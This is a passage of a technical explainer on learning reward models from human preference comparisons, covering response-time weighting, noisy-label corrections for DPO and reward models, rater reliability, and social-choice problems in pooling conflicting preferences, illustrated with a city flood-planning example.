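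The most likely reason is that the recorded times covered much more than the choice. Raters also had to say how strong their preference was, compare the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and justify their decisions. The result is therefore good evidence against using the total time spent on a rating form, but not against timing the choice itself. Agreement worked best, but it costs more because every pair needs several ratings.

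### Average preferences of anonymous raters

Suppose the city puts two plans on its website and lets each visitor choose once, without an account. The city can't fit a reward function to each person, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices estimates something closer to a Borda count than to the average reward.

If 70% of visitors prefer plan A by 0.5 and 30% prefer plan B by 2, the average gap is 0.25 in favor of B. With *b* at 1.5, A still gets 57% of the choices. Dividing the overall mean choice by the overall mean time also favors A, by 0.09, because that ratio only works when everyone has the same gap.

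Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this by weighting each choice according to its time and averaging the results. The weight is

$$w_b(t) = \frac{\sum_{k \ge 0} \left(c_k^2/t - 1\right) e^{-c_k^2/2t}}{\sum_{k \ge 0} (-1)^k\, c_k\, e^{-c_k^2/2t}}, \qquad c_k = (2k+1)\,b$$

With *b* at 1.5, a choice counts for 2.33 if it takes 0.5 units of time, 0.84 if it takes 1 unit, 0.16 if it takes 2 and 0.006 if it takes 4, so the calculation is a vote in which quicker choices count more. Echenique and colleagues prove that each person's expected contribution equals their own *v*, so with enough visitors the average in the example approaches the correct value of 0.25 in favor of B.

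This requires everyone to have the same boundary, although the city doesn't have to know its value. Echenique and colleagues estimate the boundary by averaging $e^{-\lambda t}$ with a large λ, which gives slow answers almost no weight. They also extend the method to options with several features by fitting a linear regression to the weighted choices.

They tested it on the payment experiment that Echenique, Fallah and Jordan had used, which has 13,793 choices by 98 people. The target was the average of the preference weights fitted to each person's choices. They tried to recover the direction of this average from samples of choices that didn't show who made them. With 5,000 choices, their method reached a cosine similarity of about 0.998 (an error of about 3.6 degrees), where 1 is a perfect match, while Bradley–Terry leveled off at 0.993–0.994 (about 6.5 degrees).

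Using response times nearly halved an error that was already small. The test was also easy, because it had only two weights to recover and choosing between payments involves little reading. A flood-plan survey with stronger disagreements could benefit more, but Echenique and colleagues haven't tested anything like that.

### Adapting to a new rater

A city might also want to predict a new official's choices from only a few of that person's answers. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) train a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to do this without retraining for each person. They prove that a simple one-layer version can't adapt correctly to everyone if it is given only choices, even with unlimited examples.

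The network multiplies each choice by the difference in features between the options, averages the results and applies a fixed linear rule. But the average choice doesn't rise in proportion to the reward gap. If there is one feature, which always differs by 1, a person with a weight of 1 has a mean choice of 0.46, and a person with a weight of 4 has a mean choice of 0.96. A linear rule that is right for the first person gives the second a weight of 2.1 instead of 4. Dividing the mean choice by the mean response time would fix this, because the result is *v*/*b*, which is proportional to the reward gap.

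Sun, Xu and Wei report that adding response times substantially improved predictions on synthetic and real data. They also describe adaptation from choices alone as fundamentally impossible, which is more than they prove. Under their model, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would recover the new person's weights given unlimited choices, so the limitation comes from the simple network rather than the choices. Response times may still help a lot when the city has only a few answers from each person.

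### Other reasons for a slow answer

Reading time is probably the biggest problem when raters compare flood plans. Suppose a pair of short plans and a pair of long plans both have a gap of 1, and raters spend 1.36 minutes deciding on each pair. Reading takes one minute for the short pair and ten for the long pair. If the city divides by the total time, the gap between the short plans looks almost five times as large as the gap between the long ones.

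Li, Zhang and colleagues found that leaving reading time in the response times made little difference, but they assumed it was the same for every pair. Sawarni and colleagues show that their loss is not very sensitive to small errors in the assumed reading time, but acknowledge that this time can depend on the text. Echenique and colleagues can estimate a fixed reading time from the data, but leave variable reading times to later work. For long chatbot answers, they suggest adding a feature to the drift. This doesn't seem to solve the problem, because such a feature pushes the rater towards one option, whereas extra reading delays the choice whichever option the rater chooses.

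Distraction affects the methods differently. If a rater answers 20 easy pairs in 15 minutes and takes a 15-minute phone call during one of them, the mean time doubles and the estimated gap halves. A ranking is less affected, since the interrupted comparison drops to the bottom of its group. The weights for anonymous voters give slow answers almost no influence but can give careless quick ones too much. When *b* is 1.5, a random click after 0.1 units counts as much as 17 considered choices after 1 unit. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest using eye tracking to detect inattention, but a city could more easily record when a rater leaves the browser window.

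A cautious rater has a higher boundary and takes longer over every pair. If the city knows who gave each answer, it can estimate a boundary for each rater. It can't do this for anonymous visitors. Echenique and colleagues prove that when boundaries vary, their method's estimate approaches the lowest boundary in the group. If most people have a boundary of 1.5 and a few have 0.5, then with enough data the method treats everyone as having 0.5. A choice made after 1 unit would then count for almost nothing instead of 0.84, so a few hasty visitors could outweigh everyone else. Echenique and colleagues recommend a separate boundary for each identifiable group, such as people who used the same interface.

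A person's caution can also vary from one answer to the next. In the earlier example of raters who rushed long plans, choices alone made the gap between the short plans look larger than the equal gap between the long ones. The ratio of choice to time makes it look smaller, at 0.67 for the short plans and 2 for the long ones. Combining the log odds with the ratio, as in the calculation of *v* above, gives the correct gap of 1 for both. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a combined estimator of this kind was less reliable than the plain ratio, but each simulated person had a constant boundary, so the simulations didn't include the variation in caution that is the main reason for combining them.

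Deadlines distort the ratio too, because they cut off more answers on close pairs. With *b* at 1.5 and a limit of 1 unit, the remaining answers take 0.65 units on average for a gap of 0.5 and 0.57 for a gap of 2. The estimated gaps are 0.97 and 1.74, so the larger gap looks 1.8 times the smaller one instead of 4 times. Sawarni and colleagues cap very long times in some of their proofs and bound the resulting error, according to Echenique, Fallah and Jordan. Capping a time still keeps the rater's choice, which a deadline can lose. If the city wants to measure strength of preference, it should set a limit that few raters reach and treat each time-out as an answer that would have taken longer than the limit.

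### Recording usable times

Echenique and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times. MultiPref is an exception, but it records only the time spent on the whole rating form. The city should therefore record separately when each plan appears, when the rater chooses, and when they finish any further questions. It could also replace long plans with one-page summaries, so that reading takes up less of the total time.

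Before using response times, the city can check them against the questions it already repeats to measure consistency. If slow answers indicate weak preferences, each rater should change their answer more often on pairs that took them a long time, even among plans of similar length. If raters don't, the city should leave the times out, because using MultiPref's times made the reward model worse.

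## Training on unreliable labels

Raters sometimes misread a plan, press the wrong button or guess, so some recorded answers are the opposite of what they would choose with care. The label-flip model describes the simplest case. The rater forms a preference by the Bradley–Terry rule, and with a fixed probability ε, the flip rate, the dataset records the opposite answer. If raters truly prefer plan A with probability *p*, A appears to win with probability

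$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

With a true preference of 90% and a flip rate of 20%, the observed preference rate is 72% + 2% = 74%. A learner that does not account for the flips fits a reward gap of ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05 instead of 2.20.

| True preference for A | True gap | Appears as | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
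| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |

A lower β would shrink all these gaps in proportion, but flips shrink the large gaps most, because no pair can appear more uneven than 80 to 20. Although the plans stay in the same order, the last gap in the table looks about twice as large as the second when it is actually four times as large. This distortion matters if the city has to weigh a small chance of a very bad outcome.

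### Correcting for a known flip rate

If ε is known, the learner can build it into the loss. Let *d* be the reward gap in favor of the plan the rater chose, and let L(*d*) = −log σ(*d*) be the ordinary loss. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) compares several versions of the loss. The last column shows the gap each one produces when 74% of answers favor A and ε is 20%.

| Loss | Formula | Fitted gap |
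|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L(*d*) | 1.05 |
| Flip likelihood | −log[(1 − ε)σ(*d*) + εσ(−*d*)] | 2.20 |
| Conservative | (1 − ε)L(*d*) + εL(−*d*) | 0.59 |
| Unbiased | [(1 − ε)L(*d*) − εL(−*d*)] / (1 − 2ε) | 2.20 |

The unbiased loss counts each answer as 1.33 votes for the chosen plan and −0.33 votes for the other. If 74 of 100 answers favor A and 26 favor B, the adjusted totals are 90 and 10. The conservative loss, also known as label smoothing, narrows the original 74 to 26 gap further, because it adds flips to labels that already contain them. It can stop a network from becoming overconfident, but it can't recover the size of a preference.

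Chowdhury and colleagues designed their loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the loss also works for reward models. For a simplified class of language models, they prove that the error is at most proportional to 1/((1 − 2ε)√n), where ε is the flip rate and n is the number of labels. By this bound, getting the same error guarantee as with clean data takes 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

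The correction is sensitive to the assumed flip rate. If the city assumes 15% when the true rate is 20%, the fitted gap is 1.68. If it assumes 25%, the gap is 3.89, and above 26% there is no finite solution. Guessing too low is therefore safer than guessing too high. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that methods that estimate flip rates can be brittle in reward modeling. The city could measure the rate directly by including some pairs with an obvious winner.

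### When flips depend on the pair

A uniform flip rate below 50% never changes which plan wins a majority. If the rate varies, the fitted reward function can rank plans incorrectly even when every rate is below 50%. The same can happen when β varies.

Suppose raters compare plans A and B only with the current plan, C. They truly prefer A to C 90% of the time and B to C 75% of the time. Plan A is long and confusing, so 35% of the answers about it are flipped, compared with 5% for B. A then appears to beat C 62% of the time, and B 72.5% of the time. The true rewards are 2.20 for A and 1.10 for B, but the fitted rewards are 0.49 for A and 0.97 for B.

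Correcting both pairs with the average flip rate of 20% changes the rewards to 0.85 and 1.95, which increases B's false lead from 0.48 to 1.10. Only correcting each kind of pair with its own flip rate recovers the right order.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, found a similar problem in simulations where label flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. Correcting for a single flip rate reduced the relative error in the fitted weights from 0.67 to 0.56. But the error in the weights' direction, meaning their sizes relative to each other, stayed at 0.59. The paper's own method reduced it only to 0.57, while a fit to the correct labels reached 0.15. So when errors depend on the content, the city will probably gain more from rewriting confusing plans than from changing the loss.

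### Estimating a reliability for each rater

If some raters are more careful than others, the learner can give each rater *k* their own rationality parameter, $\beta_k$. The chance that this rater prefers A to B is then $\sigma(\beta_k (r_A - r_B))$. The learner can estimate the rewards and the reliabilities together:

1. Give every rater the same β and fit the rewards.
2. For each rater, find the β that makes their answers most likely under those rewards.
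3. Fit the rewards again with the new values of β, keeping their average at 1 to fix the scale.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

Under this model, it takes three answers from raters with a β of 1 to cancel one opposite answer from a rater with a β of 3. Crowd-BT (2013), an older alternative, gives each rater a flip rate. This suits raters who make mistakes on easy and hard questions alike, while β is better for those who make them mainly on close pairs.

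Estimating a separate reliability for each rater works best when each has answered many questions and reliability varies mostly between people. It doesn't help when everyone is careful with short plans and careless with long ones. Without independent evidence of who is right, the learner estimates reliability from how well each rater's answers agree with the fitted rewards, so if most raters make the same mistake, one who avoids it will look unreliable.

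*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley–Terry model to account for how well a rater's feedback can be expected to match their true preferences, given what the rater knows. In a setting where raters were likely to misjudge, the resulting models put more weight on factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods.

### Combining several raters on each pair

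RGPO, a method presented at the ICML conference in 2026, estimates reliability from pairs that several people have rated. It comes from Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, and works as follows:

1. Record each answer as A, B or a tie.
2. For each pair, estimate the probability that the true answer is A, B or a tie, given the current estimates of how reliable the raters are.
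3. For each rater, estimate how often they give each answer when the true one is A, B or a tie.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.
5. Label each pair with its most probable answer, and drop the ties.
6. Weight each remaining pair by how strongly its raters agree, counting reliable raters for more.

The agreement score in step 6 is 1 minus the entropy of the weighted vote. For five equally reliable raters, it is 1 if they all agree and 0.03 if they split 3 to 2. A smoothing formula turns these scores into training weights of 0.88 and 0.51, so a 3-to-2 vote still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

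Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref and on HelpSteer2, which has 11,824 pairs. They combined it with three training methods and two language models, and measured how often a language model judge rated the trained models' answers above GPT-4's. RGPO improved 32 of the 36 scores, 15 of them significantly. For Llama-3-8B trained on MultiPref with DPO, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 35.6% to 38.3%.

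Most of that gain came from the new labels. Without the weights in step 6, the score was still 37.5%, but without the reliability estimates it was 35.8%, almost the same as without RGPO. With the new labels, RGPO dropped 29% of the pairs in MultiPref as ties, compared with 12% when every rater counted equally. So part of the benefit may come from leaving out pairs on which nobody has a clear preference.

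The results for HelpSteer2 are harder to interpret because the dataset doesn't identify its raters. Huang and colleagues treated all the first answers as coming from one person, all the second answers as coming from another, and so on. In MultiPref, which does identify raters, the lowest reliability scores mostly belonged to people who had rated very few pairs. A city using RGPO should therefore pull scores based on few ratings towards the average, or a newcomer's first few answers could determine how much their later ones count.

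### Earlier methods for finding bad labels

Most datasets have only one label per pair, so researchers have also looked for errors by comparing each label with the reward model's prediction. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat bad labels as rare outliers. Their method, R3M, adds a correction $\delta_i$ to the reward gap for each label and charges a penalty of λ times its size. Training alternates between two steps:

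1. With the reward model fixed, set each correction to $\delta_i = \max\{\log(1/\lambda - 1) - d_i,\ 0\}$, where $d_i$ is the predicted gap in favor of the chosen plan.
2. With the corrections fixed, update the reward model, using $d_i + \delta_i$ in place of $d_i$.

Suppose λ is 0.2 and the reward model scores the chosen plan 1 point lower than the rejected one. R3M's correction is 1.39 + 1 = 2.39, which raises the predicted probability of the label from 27% to 80%. The label's influence on the model, which is 1 minus this probability, falls from 0.73 to 0.2. This influence never exceeds λ, however badly the label fits. But R3M never reverses a label, so a wrong label still trains the model in the wrong direction.

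In tests on three simulated robots, with three types of error at three levels each, R3M beat the ordinary loss in 26 of 27 cases. At the highest level of random error, for example, a four-legged robot trained with R3M earned 66% of the reward it would get by training on the true reward function, compared with 53% for the ordinary loss. Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M recovers the true reward if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. This condition fits a large dataset with a few careless or malicious answers, but not a steady error rate, because doubling the labels then doubles the errors.

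RIME, from Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, discards suspect labels while the reward model is still training. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorize errors. At each update it does the following:

1. Compute −log of the probability that the reward model gives each label.
2. Train on the labels below a lower threshold.
3. Reverse the labels above a fixed upper threshold, and train on those too.
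4. Leave out the rest for this update.

With thresholds of 2 and 4, for example, RIME would leave out labels with a predicted probability between 1.8% and 13.5% and reverse those below 1.8%. The lower threshold (2 in this example) adjusts during training and is more tolerant at first. A poor early model would discard good labels and then learn from the rest, so Cheng and colleagues first train the reward model to value unfamiliar states instead of starting from random weights. They report that RIME significantly outperformed earlier methods on simulated robot tasks where a program had flipped labels at random. RIME suits robots that keep learning from a small, growing set of answers.

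Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, used the average of ten reward models to look for wrong labels in an Anthropic dataset. The average contradicted about a quarter of the models' own training labels. A new model trained only on the fifth of the data whose labels the average contradicted most strongly did worse than chance on other pairs of responses, so many of those labels were probably wrong. Wang and colleagues found that reversing or softening such labels, instead of discarding the data, worked well.

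Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, drop pairs that a first reward model scores as nearly equal, and report better reward models and better-aligned language models. Their filter uses only the size of the predicted gap, so it keeps pairs even when the first model gives the rejected response a much higher score.

### How well newer methods find the errors

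It is often impossible to tell whether a single label is wrong. A label favoring the worse plan may be an error, or it may be one of the minority of choices that favor the worse plan under the Bradley–Terry model. Luo and colleagues prove that if each label is equally likely to be flipped or correct, even someone who knows the true rewards will misclassify at least 27% of labels when the reward gap is 1, and at least 5% when it is 3.

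The RW-DPO method gives each label a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 means the label is trustworthy, 0.5 means it is uninformative, and 0 means it should be reversed. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating the weights. A penalty keeps each weight at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. In simulations where only clear-cut labels were flipped, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and under 1% of the others.

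They then trained a small language model on 19,852 comparisons, some with labels flipped at random. Each score is how often a reward model preferred the trained model's responses to those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels, so 50% is a tie.

| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative loss | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
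| Unbiased loss, true flip rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO blends each label with its opposite, in proportions that depend on how well the label fits the model. It did as well as RW-DPO, although its corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the good ones. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, scoring 53.8% and 52.8%. They may therefore succeed less by finding errors than by responding more mildly to labels that don't fit. A city could use either method to train a model, but a flag doesn't prove that a rater was wrong.

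Label errors also become harder to find as they become more common. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), a network that learned a weight for each pair could separate flipped labels from good ones when 20% or 30% of the labels were flipped. At 40%, it could hardly tell them apart in a dataset of conversations.

### Training on the spread of answers

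If 60% of raters prefer plan A, a majority vote records only that A won. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to every answer keeps the 60–40 split, so the simplest way to preserve disagreement is to skip the vote before training.

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) goes further and trains language models to predict how raters would split on a new pair. These calibrated autoraters give a probability instead of a verdict. If each training pair has several labels, the model learns to state the share that favored B. If each pair has only one label, the model states a probability *p* that the rater chose B and receives the reward 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the rater chose B and 0 otherwise. The average reward is highest when *p* equals the share of people who prefer B. If that share is 70%, the average reward is 0.79 for stating 70%, 0.75 for stating 50% and 0.70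 for stating 100%.

Training with this reward raised Gemma-2-9B's agreement with the majority from 78% to 87% of pairs. The model also gave the same verdict in both orders 89% of the time, up from 73%. On a separate test where three human experts labeled each pair, it agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But the training labels came from Google's Gemini, which answered as a different invented person each time, so the model learned the spread of Gemini's answers rather than a real population's.

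This approach suits questions on which people really disagree and the city wants to know by how much. It doesn't remove errors, though. If 20% of labels are flipped, a model that predicts the spread of labels perfectly will output 74–26 when the true preference is 90–10.

### A thousand labels: new pairs or repeats

Suppose the city can afford 1,000 labels. It can collect one label for each of 1,000 pairs, or three labels for each of 333 pairs and use the majority. If each label is independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority label is wrong 10.4% of the time.

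The cleaner labels don't make up for the smaller number of pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound is proportional to 1/((1 − 2ε)√*n*), where *n* is the number of pairs, and the bound is about 31% larger for the 333 majority labels. By this measure, the majority labels are equivalent to about 580 pairs with a single label, and would be equivalent to at most about 750 even if raters were barely better than chance. Keeping the three answers separate instead of taking a vote recovers much of the loss, but the answers still cover fewer plans.

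Li and colleagues found some evidence that labeling many pairs once works better than labeling fewer pairs repeatedly. Their models did better when trained on 50,000 pairs with one label each than on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. However, they also used different training methods for the two sets of models, so the number of pairs may not explain the whole difference.

At an error rate of 20%, collecting three labels per pair becomes the better choice once preparing a pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label. A flood plan may need weeks of engineering work, so the city could easily exceed that ratio, but a company comparing chatbot answers does not.

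The city still needs some repeats to measure how much its raters disagree, so it could have 850 pairs rated once and another 50 rated three times. Three answers may not settle a contested question. If 60% of people prefer A, a majority of three will pick B 35% of the time. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating such a split to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels per pair, depending on the split and the required confidence.

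### The case against filtering

Filtering removes real preferences along with the errors. In the example at the start of this section, 26 of the 100 answers favored plan B. On average, 18 of these are flips and 8 are genuine. Discarding all 26 makes the raters look unanimous, and the fitted gap, which should be 2.20, grows without limit. When the true gap is only 1, about 40% of the answers that contradict it are flips, and the rest are genuine.

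The damage is worse when the genuine answers come from one group. Suppose 80 homeowners all prefer a flood wall, and 20 tenants all prefer help with evacuation. A learner that assumes everyone shares one reward function can't distinguish this from 100 homeowners with a 20% flip rate, and a filter would delete every tenant's answer. RGPO would give the tenants low reliability scores for disagreeing with the majority, then give their votes less weight on other questions too.

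*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model for a minority group using only the group's answers that contradict a general reward model, which leaves a third to a half of the data. A noise filter would discard exactly these answers. Neither method can distinguish an error from a difference in values using a single label, so each has to assume one or the other.

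Repeating questions can help, because the tenants will nearly always give the same answer and careless homeowners often won't. Filtering by consistency is therefore fairer to minorities than filtering by agreement. It can still shift the result if consistent raters hold different views from the others, as Ghafouri and colleagues found for ratings of harm. They also object to the common practice of dropping questions with high disagreement, because this excludes genuinely complex cases.

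Filtering raters by agreement may be appropriate if they are supposed to apply someone else's standard. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT partly by how well they agreed with the researchers' own rankings, and openly said it was training the model on the researchers' preferences. A city that wants its raters to apply an engineering standard could do the same. But if the raters are there to represent residents, filtering would remove people the city meant to consult.

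Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency improves reward models, and no later study appears to have tested it directly. In the closest test, Huang and colleagues removed the MultiPref answers in which raters had expressed the least confidence. The length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% to 36.1%, but the unadjusted score fell from 39.5% to 38.7%. But stated confidence isn't the same as consistency, and the test measured a finished language model rather than a reward model.

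The city could run the missing test on its own data. It would train one reward model on all the answers, a second after removing the least consistent raters, and a third after removing the same number of raters at random. It should then check separately how well each model predicts new answers from homeowners and from tenants, including people the filter would have removed.

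## Combining people whose goals conflict

In a city planning for floods, homeowners who want a flood wall and tenants who want help with evacuation may all be careful, consistent raters, so more data won't settle their disagreement. The city needs a rule for turning their conflicting preferences into one decision. If it fits a single reward function to everyone's pooled answers, it has implicitly chosen such a rule.

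### Pooling answers is already a vote

Suppose 60% of residents prefer plan A to plan B by 1 unit, and 40% prefer B to A by 5 units. If everyone reliably chooses the plan they prefer, A gets 60% of the answers, and the Bradley–Terry fit scores it higher than B by ln(60/40) = 0.41. But the average resident is better off with B, by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units. The fit favors A because, when choices are this reliable, it depends only on how many residents prefer each plan, not on how strongly they prefer it.

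Less reliable raters would give the city a better answer here. If everyone follows the softmax rule with β = 1, people who slightly prefer A choose it only 73% of the time, while people who strongly prefer B almost always choose B. A then gets 44% of the answers, so B wins. A wins only when β is above about 1.6.

Suppose residents rank three plans, with 60% ranking A first, B second and C third, and 40% ranking B first, C second and A third. The Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule, scores each plan by adding up the share of answers it wins against each of the others.

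| Plan | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

B has the highest score, and the Bradley–Terry fit also ranks it first, with rewards of 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. Yet 60% of residents prefer A to B, and if the city drops C from the list, A's fitted reward is 0.41 higher than B's. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pattern, with five people choosing a color, to argue against standard RLHF.

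B is a defensible choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of residents rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda count as favoring broadly acceptable options, and mentions the classic complaint that such options are often bland. Letting C's presence determine whether A or B wins is harder to defend. Everyone ranks C directly below B, so C could just be a slightly worse copy of B that B's supporters submitted to help it win.

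### The theorem and its conditions

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled answers ranks options by their Borda counts. The theorem assumes unlimited answers, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a learner that can give each option any reward, and a penalty on large rewards so that a best fit always exists.

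If we ignore the penalty, this follows because the fit matches each plan's predicted wins to its actual wins. When all pairs are equally common, a plan with more wins must have a higher reward.

The conditions matter in practice because the person who schedules the questions can change the winner without changing anyone's answers. In the three-plan example, the fit puts A first if the city asks people to compare A and B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

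Taking a majority vote on each pair before training also changes the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat. A beats both B and C, so A wins. A city that takes majority votes only to remove careless errors might not notice that it has also changed the voting rule.

Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can reward them for it. If just over a third of A's supporters say they prefer C to B, B's score falls below A's 1.2 and A wins. Residents who care about the outcome have more reason to do this than hired workers.

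Halpern and colleagues also describe a correction for near-duplicates, which gives each option less weight when others are close to it. It wouldn't help here, because B still wins by 0.575 to 0.55 if B and C each count for half as much as A. The correction assumes that people are nearly indifferent between near-duplicates, but in this example everyone notices that C is a little worse.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled fit does rank options by average utility when people's departures from the average are independent across options and have the same distribution for each one. The result excludes some unusual distributions. The condition fails if half a city loves a proposed flood wall and half hates it, while nobody minds new road signs, because opinions vary much more about the wall than about the signs.

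They also show that the fit can be wrong even when every majority prefers the option with the higher average utility. In the three-plan example, suppose the 60% value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the 40% value them at 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 6, 1.4 and 0.4, and a majority prefers A to each of the others, but the fit still ranks B first. No other method of fitting the comparisons can always recover the order of the averages, because populations with different averages can give identical answers.

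### Unanimous preferences that a reward model can reverse

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, judges voting rules by axioms, which are properties that a reasonable rule should have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward learning:

- **Pareto optimality.** If everyone prefers one option to another, the reward function ranks it higher.
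- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If the majority preferences on all pairs fit together into one ranking, the reward function produces that ranking, as long as the reward model can represent it.

The pooled fit fails the second axiom in the three-plan example, where the majorities rank the plans A, B, C and the fit ranks them B, A, C. It satisfies the first axiom as long as each plan has its own reward and all pairs are compared equally often. Ge and colleagues prove that the fit can fail both axioms if the reward is a weighted sum of features, and that this holds for a wide range of convex losses besides Bradley–Terry.

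In an invented case, 80% of the city's residents care only about how many homes stay dry, and 20% care only about the chance that ambulances can reach the hospital. Everyone chooses reliably, and the city asks about all six pairs of plans equally often.

| Plan | Homes kept dry | Chance of reaching the hospital | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 60% | 95% | 0 |
| X | 65% | 75% | 0.80 |
| Y | 90% | 40% | 1.76 |
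| Z | 61% | 96% | −0.07 |

Plan Z keeps more homes dry than plan W and gives better access to the hospital. Every resident prefers Z, but the fitted model ranks it lower because both weights are negative: −0.027 per percentage point of dry homes and −0.047 per point of hospital access. The model therefore lowers a plan's score for improving either one.

The other five comparisons all involve giving up hospital access for dry homes, and the majority wins each 80 to 20. Negative weights reproduce those splits best. The unanimous comparison has little influence because Z and W differ by only one point on each feature, so changing the weights barely changes its predicted result. The city could prevent this error by requiring both weights to be positive, but only if it already knows that nobody wants less of either feature.

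A more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee a solution. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and a suitable limit on its weights. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), a richer set of features lets the model tell more options apart, but it also exposes more cycles in the pooled preferences, which no single score can fit.

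Hollender and Kraiczy find a setting in which a linear reward always respects unanimity. The comparisons must cover every direction in feature space equally, so that no trade-off is more common than another, and the two options in every comparison must be the same distance apart. The guarantee then extends to pairs that nobody has compared. Majority consistency can still fail, and if the distances vary, unanimity can fail too.

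The second condition is easy to meet, since the city can rescale each difference before fitting. In the example, rescaling all six is enough to put Z above W. Covering every direction equally is harder, because real plans that protect more homes also tend to cost more or block more roads. The city may have to write artificial plans for raters to compare, or give more weight to the rarer trade-offs. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how to do this efficiently.

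Ge and colleagues propose a rule that ranks options without minimizing a loss. It considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. From the options that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one that beats the most others by majority vote. It then fills second place the same way, and so on. In the example, this gives Y, X, Z, W. The rule satisfies both axioms if a linear reward can represent each person's own ranking.

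Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption by letting each option's reward depart from the linear formula. They look for the smallest total departure that satisfies the axioms. These departures exist only for options that raters have compared, so the city could score a new plan only with the linear part. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also penalize the linear part's violations. On a dataset of human deliberation, their method produced 16% fewer violations of the two axioms than a linear Bradley–Terry fit. This modest gain suggests that much of the conflict was beyond what a linear reward could express.

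### How much average utility comparisons can lose

Even a rule that satisfies both axioms can choose a plan with low average utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means people could end up with a fifth of the average utility that was possible. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows the softmax rule with the same β.

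They prove that if each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options, even with unlimited people. The Borda count's distortion is always higher than this, but never higher than its square.

| β | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
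| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss grows with β because more reliable choices reveal less about strength of preference, as in the first example. Suppose 20% of residents value an evacuation plan at 1 and all other plans at 0, while the remaining 80% value the evacuation plan at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. With β = 5, the residents' pooled choices between any two plans split almost exactly 50–50. The evacuation plan has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others has 0.08, but the pooled choices don't show this difference. If there are many plans, the city will probably pick one of the others, reducing average utility by a factor of about 2.5.

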